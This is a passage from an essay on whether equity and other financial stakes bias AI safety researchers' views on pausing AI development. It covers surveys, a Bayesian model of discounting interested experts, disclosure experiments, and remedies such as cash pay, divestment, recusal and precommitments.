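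Checking whether a stake has shaped a view matters most where evidence can't settle the argument, as in much of this dispute. A biased reading of a forecast, for example, can go uncorrected for years. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare opposing arguments about existential risk from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were over what causes what, and 26% were over forecasts. Only 19% were over present facts and 11% over values.

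### Vesting dates and selling dates

Companies set most vesting dates when they hire people, so these dates don't depend on what anyone later thinks about a pause. This makes them useful for testing whether a stake affects what people do. Suppose two groups of employees are alike except that one group's first shares vested in May and the other's will vest in July. In June, the company has a serious safety failure. If 4% of the first group resign in protest but only 1% of the second do, unvested shares are probably keeping some people in their jobs.

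Coxon is a counterexample, since he didn't wait for his shares to vest. But one person can't show that vesting has no effect, because the people who do wait attract no attention. To test for an effect, researchers would need the start and departure dates of hundreds of employees. They would also have to allow for people who leave soon after vesting because they always meant to, and for later shares, which usually vest monthly.

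The end of Anthropic's main lock-ups in spring 2027 will be a more visible test. If concern for the share price has kept employees quiet, more of them should criticise the company or call for a pause once they have sold. But the sales will also make them rich enough to quit, and people who no longer need a job can say things they have believed for years. More criticism would therefore suggest that money had kept people quiet, but it wouldn't show that money had changed their beliefs. Less criticism would also be hard to interpret, because the most discontented employees might retire. Some employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, so any change in what they say might begin before the lock-ups end.

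People's beliefs probably don't change as soon as their financial stake ends. Someone who has spent four years finding reasons why her company shouldn't stop is unlikely to abandon them the day she sells her shares.

### Surveys of industry and academic researchers

If stakes in AI companies make people less worried, researchers in industry should be less worried than academics. The largest comparison, a survey of 2,778 people reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction in both groups. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median chance of 12.75% to an extremely good result from AI that can do every task better than people, compared with 10% among academics. People who had thought a lot about the question gave a higher median chance of extinction, 9%, so attention to the subject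 made more difference to that estimate than working in industry.

But "industry" includes people at companies that merely use AI, which might lose little from a pause. A similar median could therefore hide a difference at the few companies that matter most here.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what rate of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. This is close to asking about coordinated pacing. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The main results don't divide these answers by employer, but the anonymised data are public, so another researcher may be able to do so. The survey dates from October 2023, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

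For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, of whom 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most safety researchers preferred to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon". But the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and Field didn't separate those at AI companies from the rest. The gap between academics and industry is also small for a sample of this size.

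Differences are easier to find on a question that directly affects companies' costs. Tech Brew (2025) described a survey in which 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to say companies should need creators' explicit permission. This pattern fits the idea that people lean towards their employer's interests, but people who are relaxed about copyright may also be more willing to work for an AI company.

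The podcast study covers what people say in public. In their supplement, Koçak and colleagues compare the attitudes of guests from different professions across 1,943 conclusions about AI, many labelled under more than one topic. After allowing for topic, gender and date, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about 43% lower for industry leaders than for academics, and about 55% lower for technical staff in industry. Leaders were also more likely than academics to be optimistic, but there was no clear difference between technical staff and academics on optimism. Guests who worked in both industry and academia resembled the technical staff.

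Leaders, who tend to own the most, were the most positive, which is what we would expect if stakes shape opinions. But a leader's job also includes sounding positive in a long interview that customers and investors may hear. The host chose the guests, many of them came from companies that don't build frontier models, and the conclusions were about many AI topics, including education and robots. Language models, including some built by Anthropic and OpenAI, did the labelling.

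None of these surveys compares safety researchers' views on a pause across employers. The claim that company researchers oppose a pause more than similar people elsewhere therefore rests mostly on anecdotes, and the charge that a stake has shaped their views depends on that claim.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A useful study would start before people took jobs. Researchers could recruit several hundred applicants for safety jobs at companies, universities and nonprofits, and ask them separate questions about a company stopping alone, a coordinated pause, pacing and a prohibition on superintelligence. They would repeat the questions every six months, including to people who had changed jobs or left the field.

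The most informative comparison would be between people who accepted an offer from a frontier AI company and people who declined one. The company wanted both groups, so its preferences couldn't explain a difference in their views, but the candidates' own preferences could. If those who accepted were already more sceptical of a pause in the first round of answers, that would be selection. If the two groups started with similar views and diverged later, that would be influence of some kind.

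To find out which kind, the study would also need to record each person's salary, shares, vesting dates and funders. If the views of people with large holdings shifted further than those of colleagues paid in cash for the same work, money would be a plausible cause. If everyone's views shifted equally, the cause would more likely be colleagues or inside knowledge. To help distinguish the influence of colleagues from inside knowledge, the study could ask people to forecast things that would soon be known, such as how the next model would perform on a safety test. People who had learned something useful should forecast better than outsiders.

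The study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose 50% of safety researchers outside companies support a coordinated pause and 35% of those at companies do. A single survey would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. Following the same people over time would reduce the number needed, but many would drop out, and those who felt awkward about having changed their minds might drop out first.

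An outside organisation would need to hold the names, and companies would need to promise not to ask for them. The study would also need funding, and most of the obvious funders have a stake in the answer. A company researcher and a pause advocate could get around this by designing the study together and publishing the questions, the planned analysis and their predictions before anyone saw the results.

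## How much to discount an interested person's view

No survey yet shows how much a stake affects safety researchers' views on a pause, but people still have to decide how much weight to give those views. If Ruth, who owns shares in her company, says that a coordinated pause would be a mistake, the right weight depends partly on whether she has offered an argument, which a listener can examine, or only her judgement, which the listener has to take on trust.

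### Arguments and testimony

Suppose Ruth argues that inspectors couldn't enforce a pause, because a company could secretly train a model on chips spread across dozens of small data centres. A critic replies that she owns shares in an AI company. Her shares don't affect whether inspectors would find the chips, and the argument would be just as good if a pause advocate had made it. Rejecting it because of who made it is an ad hominem fallacy.

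Mentioning her shares isn't always a fallacy, though. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss Wilma, who says that reports about acid rain are exaggerated. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company, so people shouldn't take her argument at face value. Krabbe and Walton think his remark is useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job. She can answer it, perhaps by citing an independent investigation that reached the same conclusion. Bob would go wrong only if he treated his remark as settling the matter.

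If Wilma had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she worked for a coal company. Safety researchers at AI companies are in the same position. If they oppose a pause, critics can point to their shares, and if they support one, critics can ask why they haven't resigned. Each objection may be fair by itself, but someone who uses both to dismiss the researchers will dismiss them whatever they say.

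Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions to ask about such attacks, including whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility, and whether the critic concludes that her claim is false or only that her word deserves less weight. Ruth's shares could be a reason to give her word less weight, but they would not show that a pause would work.

The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, doubts that people really reject claims merely because the person making them has an interest. He gives the example of a climate scientist who told an audience that nearly all criticism of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change of policy. When Hitchcock wrote to him, the scientist agreed that he had meant to warn people to examine the criticism carefully. Some remarks about pausing AI are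 warnings of this kind, such as the forum comment that it would be remiss not to mention the conflict of interest of Anthropic's analysts. Twitter accounts that dismiss warnings about AI as a paid campaign are harder to interpret so charitably.

Even when an argument seems good, the listener may have to rely on the speaker not to leave out relevant evidence. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that new information can defeat an argument that looked sound. For example, young people carrying book bags across a campus are probably students, until someone mentions that they are wearing visitor badges. Ruth might know of a study showing that scattered chips would be easy to detect and not mention it. A specialist would notice the omission but most of her readers wouldn't, so her stake gives them a reason to ask someone who disagrees with her what she has left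 out.

### Taking a claim apart

Most statements about pausing combine argument and testimony. Suppose Ruth says: "Our rivals didn't slow down when we delayed our last model, so stopping alone would just give them the lead. Our newest safety tests went well, and I think we can handle the next generation. China would never keep to a treaty anyway, and sick people can't wait."

Anyone can check whether the rivals slowed down, so Ruth's shares don't matter for that claim. Outsiders can't see the safety tests, so they depend on her to report the results honestly, including any bad ones. Her stake matters most for her confidence about the next generation and her prediction about China, because these are only her judgement until she gives reasons for them.

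Ruth's remark about sick people is a value judgement. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues in *Expert Disagreement* (2017) that technical experts deserve no special credibility on questions of values and policy. If he is right, her opinion on this point would deserve no more weight than anyone else's even if she owned no shares.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree on matters the layperson can't assess. He suggests looking at each expert's arguments, credentials, interests, biases and track record, and at how many other experts agree. If there is excellent evidence that one expert is biased and none that her rival is, and the layperson has no other reason to prefer either, Goldman thinks the layperson should trust the rival more. In the dispute over pausing, both sides usually have interests, and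 the layperson usually has other evidence to consider.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide. Most people today can't judge a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know whether it was right. Someone whose predictions are repeatedly right probably has real expertise. Nobody can check Ruth's forecast of how China would behave under a treaty that doesn't exist, but people can check her past predictions about how the next model would do on a safety test, or whether a rival would keep a promise. Being good at those wouldn't guarantee good judgement about treaties.

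He also suggests that an expert who can answer every objection, while her opponent leaves some unanswered, probably knows more, but he warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. titotal's imaginary school-leaver, Emily, relied on this kind of evidence. A motivation gap can produce it for whichever side has more people preparing answers.

### One expert with a stake

A simple probability model shows how much a person's stake should reduce the weight given to their bare judgement. It uses the Bayesian approach, which treats a statement as evidence and calculates how much that evidence should change a belief. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that this approach captures important aspects of a source's reliability that traditional accounts of argument leave out. The numbers below are invented and are not evidence about whether a pause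 would be wise.

As a baseline, an expert with no stake might say "do not pause" with probability 0.8 if a coordinated pause would be unwise and, by mistake, with probability 0.2 if it would be wise. Her statement is therefore four times as probable if a pause is unwise as if it is wise, a likelihood ratio of 4. A listener updates by multiplying the odds that a pause is unwise by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds, or 1 to 1, would move to 4 to 1, an 80% probability that a pause is unwise.

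Now suppose the expert is Ruth, and there is a 0.5 chance that her stake would make her say "do not pause" whatever the truth. The probability that she says it if a pause is unwise becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

and the probability that she says it if a pause is wise becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so a listener who starts at even odds becomes only 60% confident that a pause is unwise. The size of the discount depends on the assumed chance of bias.

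| Chance that the stake decides her answer | Likelihood ratio of "do not pause" | Belief that a pause is unwise, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

The belief never falls below 50%. If Ruth's stake is certain to decide her answer, her statement isn't evidence for or against a pause. A listener who favours a pause more whenever a shareholder opposes one is doing more than discounting that shareholder's view.

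In this model, Ruth supports a pause only when her stake hasn't decided her answer. The probability that she supports one is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if a pause is wise and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is unwise. The likelihood ratio is again 4, this time in favour of a pause, so her statement deserves as much weight as one from an expert with no stake.

Nobody has measured how likely a stake is to decide a safety researcher's answer, and evidence from medicine is only loosely comparable. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups had tested equally good drugs, the chance that sponsorship decided the answer would be 87% under the model. The same calculation with the Cochrane review's figures would give 28%. Both estimates may be too high,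 because companies may sponsor studies of more promising drugs, and neither is strong evidence about opinions on a treaty.

### When ten experts agree

Suppose ten experts all say "do not pause". If none of them had a stake and each judged independently, their combined likelihood ratio would be 4 to the tenth power, or more than a million. If each had a separate 0.5 chance of bias, it would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. That would still raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 98%, so discounted opinions can add up to strong evidence if the biases are independent.

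Ten researchers at the same company probably don't have independent biases, because they share an employer, a share price and many of their friends. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5 chance that one shared bias makes all ten say "do not pause" whatever the truth, and otherwise they judge independently. The probability that all ten say it is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.554 if a pause is unwise, and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.500 if a pause is wise.

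The ratio is about 1.1, which takes the listener from 50% to only 53%.

Ten experts who agree but might share a bias are less persuasive than one of them alone, whose likelihood ratio was 1.5. Ten unbiased experts, each with an 80% chance of being right, would all be right only about 11% of the time. When all ten agree, a shared bias is therefore the likelier explanation, and the listener should now put its probability at about 95%.

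In practice, pressure rarely sways everyone. Suppose the shared bias gives each expert a 95% chance of saying "do not pause", instead of making it certain, and nine of the ten say it. The ratio is then about 1.9, higher than the 1.1 for unanimity under the stricter bias. Some open dissent shows that people at the company can disagree, which makes the majority more believable. A company that frightens its dissenters into silence therefore also weakens the evidence its other researchers offer.

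Goldman reaches a similar result by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence for the guru's view. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. This could happen if she has her own evidence, or if she examines the first expert's reasons and is ready to reject them. Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, partly because it is harder for outsiders to see.

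David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument and thinks its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can sometimes give a stranger useful evidence. If 20 people could have followed any of several experts and all picked the one with the best record of predictions, their choice is evidence in her favor, even if they now repeat whatever she says. It would be much weaker evidence if they had picked her because she was their boss.

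The same problem arises for pause advocates. If ten campaigners learned about AI risk from the same few writers and work with one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently.

Selection also makes a head count less informative. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 80 would say "do not pause" if a pause were unwise, and 20 would say it if a pause were wise. A company hires 20 researchers who say it. A count of the whole field would be strong evidence about whether a pause is wise, but the agreement of the company's 20 researchers is no evidence, because the company could have filled those posts in either case.

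But selection doesn't weaken anybody's reasons. If one of the 20 has noticed a flaw in a proposed treaty, it is no less of a flaw because the company hired her. And a listener who asked for her opinion before she was hired, without knowing what she would say, has no reason to discount that opinion because she later received shares.

### When a statement really is against interest

Ruth's support for a pause had a ratio of 4 because the listener knew which side her stake favored. Listeners often don't know this. When people at AI companies warn that superintelligence might kill everyone, a common response is that they are advertising how powerful their products are. One participant in the online discussion of Carlsmith's equity had perhaps once expected warnings from shareholders to be especially convincing, but had come to think that outsiders struggle to tell what is good for a company.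 The participant thought such warnings might still work inside the company, where someone could tell colleagues that a safety measure would cost both her and them money.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that a company researcher's stake makes her call for a pause whether or not one is wise, and a 25% chance that it makes her oppose one regardless. The chance that she calls for a pause is then 65% if a pause is wise and 35% if it is unwise. Because the first chance is only about 1.9 times the second, her call raises the listener's belief that a pause is wise from 50% to 65%, instead of to the 80% it would reach if she had no stake.

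A listener who suspects AI company staff of self-interest when they call for a pause may be right if the pause would be short and bind every company, as the charge of regulatory capture suggests. Staff who call for their own company to stop alone are almost certainly arguing against their own interest.

A statement against interest can also deserve more weight than a neutral expert's. On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people give up a conclusion they like only when they can no longer justify it, so a shareholder may come to support a pause only if the evidence seems overwhelming to her. Suppose she would say "pause" 30% of the time if a pause were wise but only 3% of the time if it weren't. She is then 10 times as likely to say "pause" if a pause is wise as if it isn't. But she is only about 1.4 times as likely (0.97 ÷ 0.70) to say "do not pause" if a pause is unwise as if it is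 wise, because she would usually say that anyway.

Sandman advises organisations that want to convince sceptics to find an expert who leans the other way. This is sensible for a speaker, but a listener should ask how the organisation found the expert. In the original model, 10% of experts like Ruth would support a pause even if it were unwise, so a campaign that searched among 100 of them could expect to find about ten supporters. It could then put one on stage whether or not a pause was a good idea. Companies can do the same with a former pause advocate who has changed his mind. The ratio of 4 applies to an expert the listener happened to ask, not to one somebody chose for her answer.

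### The danger of discounting too much

In many fields, people gain a stake in the subject as they gain expertise. The science writer Cornelia Dean gives the example of nuclear engineers, who risked putting themselves out of business if they voiced doubts about nuclear power. Dean doesn't think they lied. She also notes that men with prostate cancer often find that surgeons recommend surgery and radiologists recommend radiation. A patient who ignored everyone with something to gain would have to choose his treatment without advice from anyone who performs it.

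Insiders at frontier AI companies present the same problem. Suppose an insider's extra knowledge would make her right 90% of the time if she were unbiased, and an outsider with no stake is right 70% of the time. The outsider's opinion has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The insider's opinion is stronger evidence than that as long as the chance that her stake decides her answer is below one in three. At a 50% chance, her ratio falls to about 1.7, which is weaker than the outsider's but still some evidence.

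A listener who tried to be fair by ignoring everyone with a stake, on both sides, would exclude company staff, campaigners, most people whose grants come from AI fortunes, and arguably professors whose pensions depend on the stock market. That would leave mostly people who have never thought much about the question. If such a person is right 55% of the time, their opinion has a ratio of about 1.2, lower than Ruth's discounted ratio of 1.5.

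People also tend to discount their opponents more than their allies. Aikin thinks we overestimate how relevant someone's character is when we disagree with them, and underestimate it when we like them. Accusations can also polarize people. Aikin cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, and some also saw hostile comments attached to it. The comments made people who already had an opinion more extreme in it. He concludes that it is best to avoid attacking the speaker when other evidence is available.

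Some of this distrust can arise without anyone reasoning badly. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) showed that people revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. The model also predicts this. Suppose two listeners both think there is a 50% chance that Ruth's stake would decide her answer, but the first thinks a pause is 10% likely to be unwise and the second thinks it is 90% likely. After she says "do not pause", the first should put the chance that her stake decided her answer at 79% and the second at 57%, so they now disagree about her as well as about pausing.

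The ratio of 1.5 already allows for the possibility that Ruth is biased, so the doubtful listener should still multiply his odds by it, which raises a 10% belief that a pause is unwise to 14%. If he instead dismisses her opinion because her disagreement makes him think she is probably biased, he counts his suspicion twice, and no shareholder's disagreement could ever change his belief.

### Three invented speakers

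Suppose governments are considering a coordinated pause lasting years, and three people give their opinions without any arguments. Ruth opposes it. Omar, who works on the same safety team and owns as many shares, supports it. Nadia, who runs a pause group, also supports it. If each speaker's stake has a 0.5 chance of deciding their answer, the model gives these results.

| Speaker | Opinion | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief, starting from 50% |
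|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, company researcher | Do not pause | 1.5 against a pause | 60% that a pause is unwise |
| Omar, company researcher | Pause | 4 for a pause | 80% that a pause is wise |
| Nadia, paid advocate | Pause | 1.5 for a pause | 60% that a pause is wise |

Ruth's and Nadia's opinions cancel out if their biases are independent, which leaves the listener with Omar's. But this depends on the details of all three cases.

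Omar's opinion would carry much less weight if the proposed pause were six months instead of several years, because it would be less clear whether his shares gave him a reason to support or oppose it. His opinion would also add little to what Nadia had said if the listener heard it because her group had searched his company for a supporter and invited him to speak.

For Nadia, a 0.5 chance is probably too low. Her job is to call publicly for a pause, so she would almost certainly do it this week whatever she now believed. At a 0.9 chance, the ratio for her statement is only 1.07. Her decision to take the job may be better evidence. If she gave up a much better-paid job for it, she acted against her financial interest at the time, though she may have gained friends and a sense of purpose. A listener could give that decision real weight and give little to her press releases, which repeat the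 view behind it.

If Ruth opposed a pause before she had any prospect of working for an AI company, her shares are no reason to discount that earlier opinion, although it is out of date.

If they then give reasons, the listener can examine these without the ratios. Ruth may point out a loophole in the proposed inspections that Omar and Nadia hadn't considered, and the loophole exists regardless of who found it. Each of them can also regain credibility on a point by conceding something. If Nadia admits that inspectors would miss small data centres, or Ruth says that inspectors would find them, the speaker's stake is a poor explanation for the remark, and the listener can give the remark about as much weight as a disinterested expert's.

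## Disclosure, divestment and other remedies

Disclosure is the easiest and most common remedy for a conflict of interest. If a researcher owns shares in an AI company, listeners can discount her opinion of a pause only if they know about the shares. But after disclosing them she still owns them, and may still be biased. Other remedies try to reduce the bias itself by changing how companies pay people or who makes the judgement. A few address confidentiality rules, which can stop people from saying what they know.

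Medicine has tried most of these remedies, but researchers have mainly studied disclosure. Graham et al. (2025) reviewed the evidence from biomedical research and called for researchers to evaluate the alternatives to disclosure.

### What happens when advisers disclose

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosure can make advice worse. They asked 147 students to play estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and sent an estimator a suggested value. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and some of their estimators read a note in large bold type explaining this. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt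 on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

| What advisers earned more for | Advice | Advice minus adviser's private estimate | Gap between advice and estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $3.61 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $7.64 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggested values by $4.00, but the estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more. Their guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was hidden. They also earned about a fifth less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

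Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate, or they may have felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned. Ruth could react either way. After declaring her shares at the start of an article, she might feel freer to leave out the best argument for a pause.

The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the prices of local houses. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. A replication also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but found little sign that listeners became less accurate. Across the original and the replication, listeners still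 earned less with disclosure.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, when listeners could punish them, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker object that these studies made lying unrealistically easy to spot, for example because advisers knew the narrow range that contained the right answer and often went outside it. Cain has an obvious interest in defending the earlier result, but the objection fits the dispute over pausing well, because there is no known answer to check advice against and Ruth probably believes what she says.

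The effect of disclosure may depend on professional norms. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. Many AI safety researchers discuss their own biases in public, as Thomas and Carlsmith did, which might make disclosure work better among them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

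Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow biased advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man offered ferry passengers a choice of $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less. They didn't want to imply that he was biased or deprive him of his bonus. In a similar experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it.

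A legislator meeting Ruth in person might feel this pressure, though someone reading her article probably wouldn't. A committee could reduce it by circulating a list of witnesses' interests before a hearing.

A disclosure can even sound like a credential. In another of Sah's experiments, men watched a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. Of those who heard him admit a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Similarly, a researcher who mentions her job at a frontier AI company tells readers both that she has a stake and that she knows the field.

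Disclosure sometimes has little effect. The Cleveland Clinic wrote to patients whose doctors had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of those patients knew about the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as patients who hadn't received the information.

Disclosure may help most before anyone has a conflict of interest. Sah reports that advisers who know they will have to disclose conflicts sometimes avoid them so that they can declare that they have none.

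### Undisclosed affiliations in AI policy writing

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article in which 17 researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" AI policies. The article didn't mention that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", without naming them or the companies.

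Although the article wasn't about pausing, a legislator who accepted its argument would probably have become less willing to support a pause, which is one of the most committal AI policies. She might have read the article differently if she had known that some of its authors worked for AI companies or owned them.

The omission doesn't show that the argument is wrong, or even that the five authors were biased. The other 12 signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues report no undisclosed ties for them. Readers could probably have found most of the affiliations by searching for the authors' names, though few readers would look up all 17.

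Disclosure rules don't fully solve the problem. According to *Moving towards less biased research*, medical journals' disclosure policies miss many financial ties between researchers and industry. Much of the argument about pausing AI takes place on blogs, podcasts and forums that have no such rules.

### What to disclose in a statement about a pause

Giving the name of an employer is a start, but readers also need to know how much the writer could lose, under which kind of pause, and whether anyone limited what she could say. Ruth might write:

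> I work on safety at a frontier AI company and own about $10 million of its shares, half of which I have pledged to charity. I can't sell most of them until spring. A coordinated pause lasting several years would probably cost me millions, but a short one might not. I have argued against a pause since 2023, a year before I joined. My employer read this article in draft and asked me to cut a paragraph about internal tests.

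The date lets readers judge whether the stake could have led to her view. The last sentence is most useful to a specialist, who can ask what the tests found. Karnofsky's 2023 disclosure included no amounts.

Nadia, the campaigner, could disclose her salary, her group's main donors and whether those donors own AI shares. She could also estimate what she would earn if she changed her mind. Her stake in her reputation is harder to declare, but she could link to her boldest past predictions.

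Such disclosures reduce privacy somewhat, and people who publish their wealth may attract requests for money or worse. Readers would learn nearly as much from a broad range, such as $5 million to $20 million. Long disclosures are easy to skip, so a writer could put a two-sentence summary at the top of an article and the details on a permanent page.

### Paying safety staff in cash

Disclosing a conflict doesn't change what Ruth would lose if her report delayed a model, but changing how she is paid could. Many professionals nonetheless think disclosure is enough. *Joint issues*, an article about surgeons' ties to the makers of an artificial hip, cites a 2013 survey in which 71% of surgeons thought that declaring payments dealt adequately with the conflict.

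When critics questioned Carlsmith's own equity, he distinguished four options. The most sweeping is for frontier AI companies to pay all staff in cash, including executives and engineers, who have more power than most safety researchers. However, young companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash, and a company that stopped would lose recruits to rivals that still offered a chance of great wealth. Anthropic could afford the change better than most, but its employees would keep the shares they already have. Charities would also lose future donations. Carlsmith guessed that many people who share his altruistic aims should be glad, on balance, that Anthropic's employees hadn't all refused equity.

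Alternatively, a company could pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay equal to that of other staff. But pay that is equal on the day of the offer can be very unequal later. Suppose Ruth takes $2 million in cash over four years while an engineer gets shares worth $2 million at the start. If the share price triples, she ends up $4 million behind the engineer, and if it halves, she ends up $1 million ahead. Researchers who expect the company to thrive would have a reason to avoid safety jobs. Senior managers would also keep their shares, and they could overrule the safety staff.

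A company could instead stop giving safety staff equity and not raise their cash pay to make up the difference. Carlsmith worried that this would hurt recruitment. Many strong researchers care somewhat about safety and also about money, and a large pay gap would push them towards making models more capable. Those who still chose safety would probably be more committed, but there would be fewer of them.

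Finally, safety staff could refuse equity voluntarily, perhaps under informal pressure from colleagues. No company would have to change its policy, but the cost would fall on the most conscientious people, who are probably the least likely to let money sway them. Charities may also lose a great deal. If an employee on Anthropic's three-for-one matching terms turned down a $2 million grant after planning to pledge half of it, charities would lose $4 million.

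Equal pay in cash seems the best of the four for people whose reports can delay a model, because it removes their interest in the share price without driving them away. The company could match their cash donations so that some of the money still goes to charity. But someone paid entirely in cash may still fear losing her salary if she annoys people, as Carlsmith pointed out. There is no direct evidence yet on whether safety staff paid in cash reach different conclusions.

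Employers in both camps could also reduce how much money people lose if they change their minds. The donor who gave Yudkowsky a lump sum did so partly for this reason. A pause group could promise Nadia a year's salary if she resigned because she no longer believed in a pause, and an AI company could let Ruth keep her unvested shares if she left over safety.

### Pledges, divestment and recusal

A binding pledge to give shares away removes the donor's private gain, but she may still want a high share price for her charities' sake. The charities could remove most of this interest by selling the shares as soon as the rules allow and holding the money in something unrelated to AI, though they would then miss any later rise in the price. A pledge that the donor can withdraw, like those of Anthropic's founders, doesn't reliably remove even the private gain.

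Divestment means selling the shares, whatever the owner does with the money. It removes the financial interest more completely than a pledge, but most Anthropic employees can't do it until the lock-ups end, and shareholders in private companies may wait years for a buyer. Selling can also lead to a large tax bill. An employee who sells after seeing an alarming test result might break insider trading law, so she would do better to schedule her sales in advance. She may still own AI shares afterwards, because an ordinary American index fund contains many of them.

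Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision. For example, a safety researcher with a large holding in her company might let someone else decide whether a model had passed a test. The company then loses her expertise on that decision, and it needs somebody qualified who has no stake, which is hard to find when most of the staff own shares. Recusal is also little use in a public debate, where a researcher could recuse herself only by saying nothing. There seem to be no public examples of a researcher at a frontier AI company recusing herself because of her shares.

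Medical bodies have struggled to follow similar rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 organisations that required most members of their guideline committees to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 issued a guideline for which most of the committee disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. The organisations may have had trouble finding enough experts without ties, which would be an even greater problem in AI.

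### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Motivated reasoning is easiest when people can decide what evidence means after seeing it. To make this harder, Ruth could write in advance that she will support her company stopping alone if two of its three main rivals match its next delay within three months. Nadia could write that she will drop her demand for a pause if outside evaluators correctly predict how the next three models will behave. Neither would have to give up any money, and readers could also see from the statements which disagreements evidence might settle.

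Kunda's review offers some support for this, since in some experiments people judged more carefully only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial publicly before it starts. *The disinformation playbook*, an article on how industries manipulate science, calls registration a good start but says more must be done.

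Some beliefs, such as Karnofsky's view of what a halt would achieve, are hard to test. Someone might also choose a condition she expects never to arise, or choose a poor one in good faith and feel bound by it.

People can also withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its unilateral commitments to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends this change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that circumstances had changed, but an advance commitment is supposed to limit flexibility. Ruth's commitment would be more binding if she let somebody else judge whether her condition had been met and promised to explain any change to it publicly.

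### Outside evaluators at AI companies

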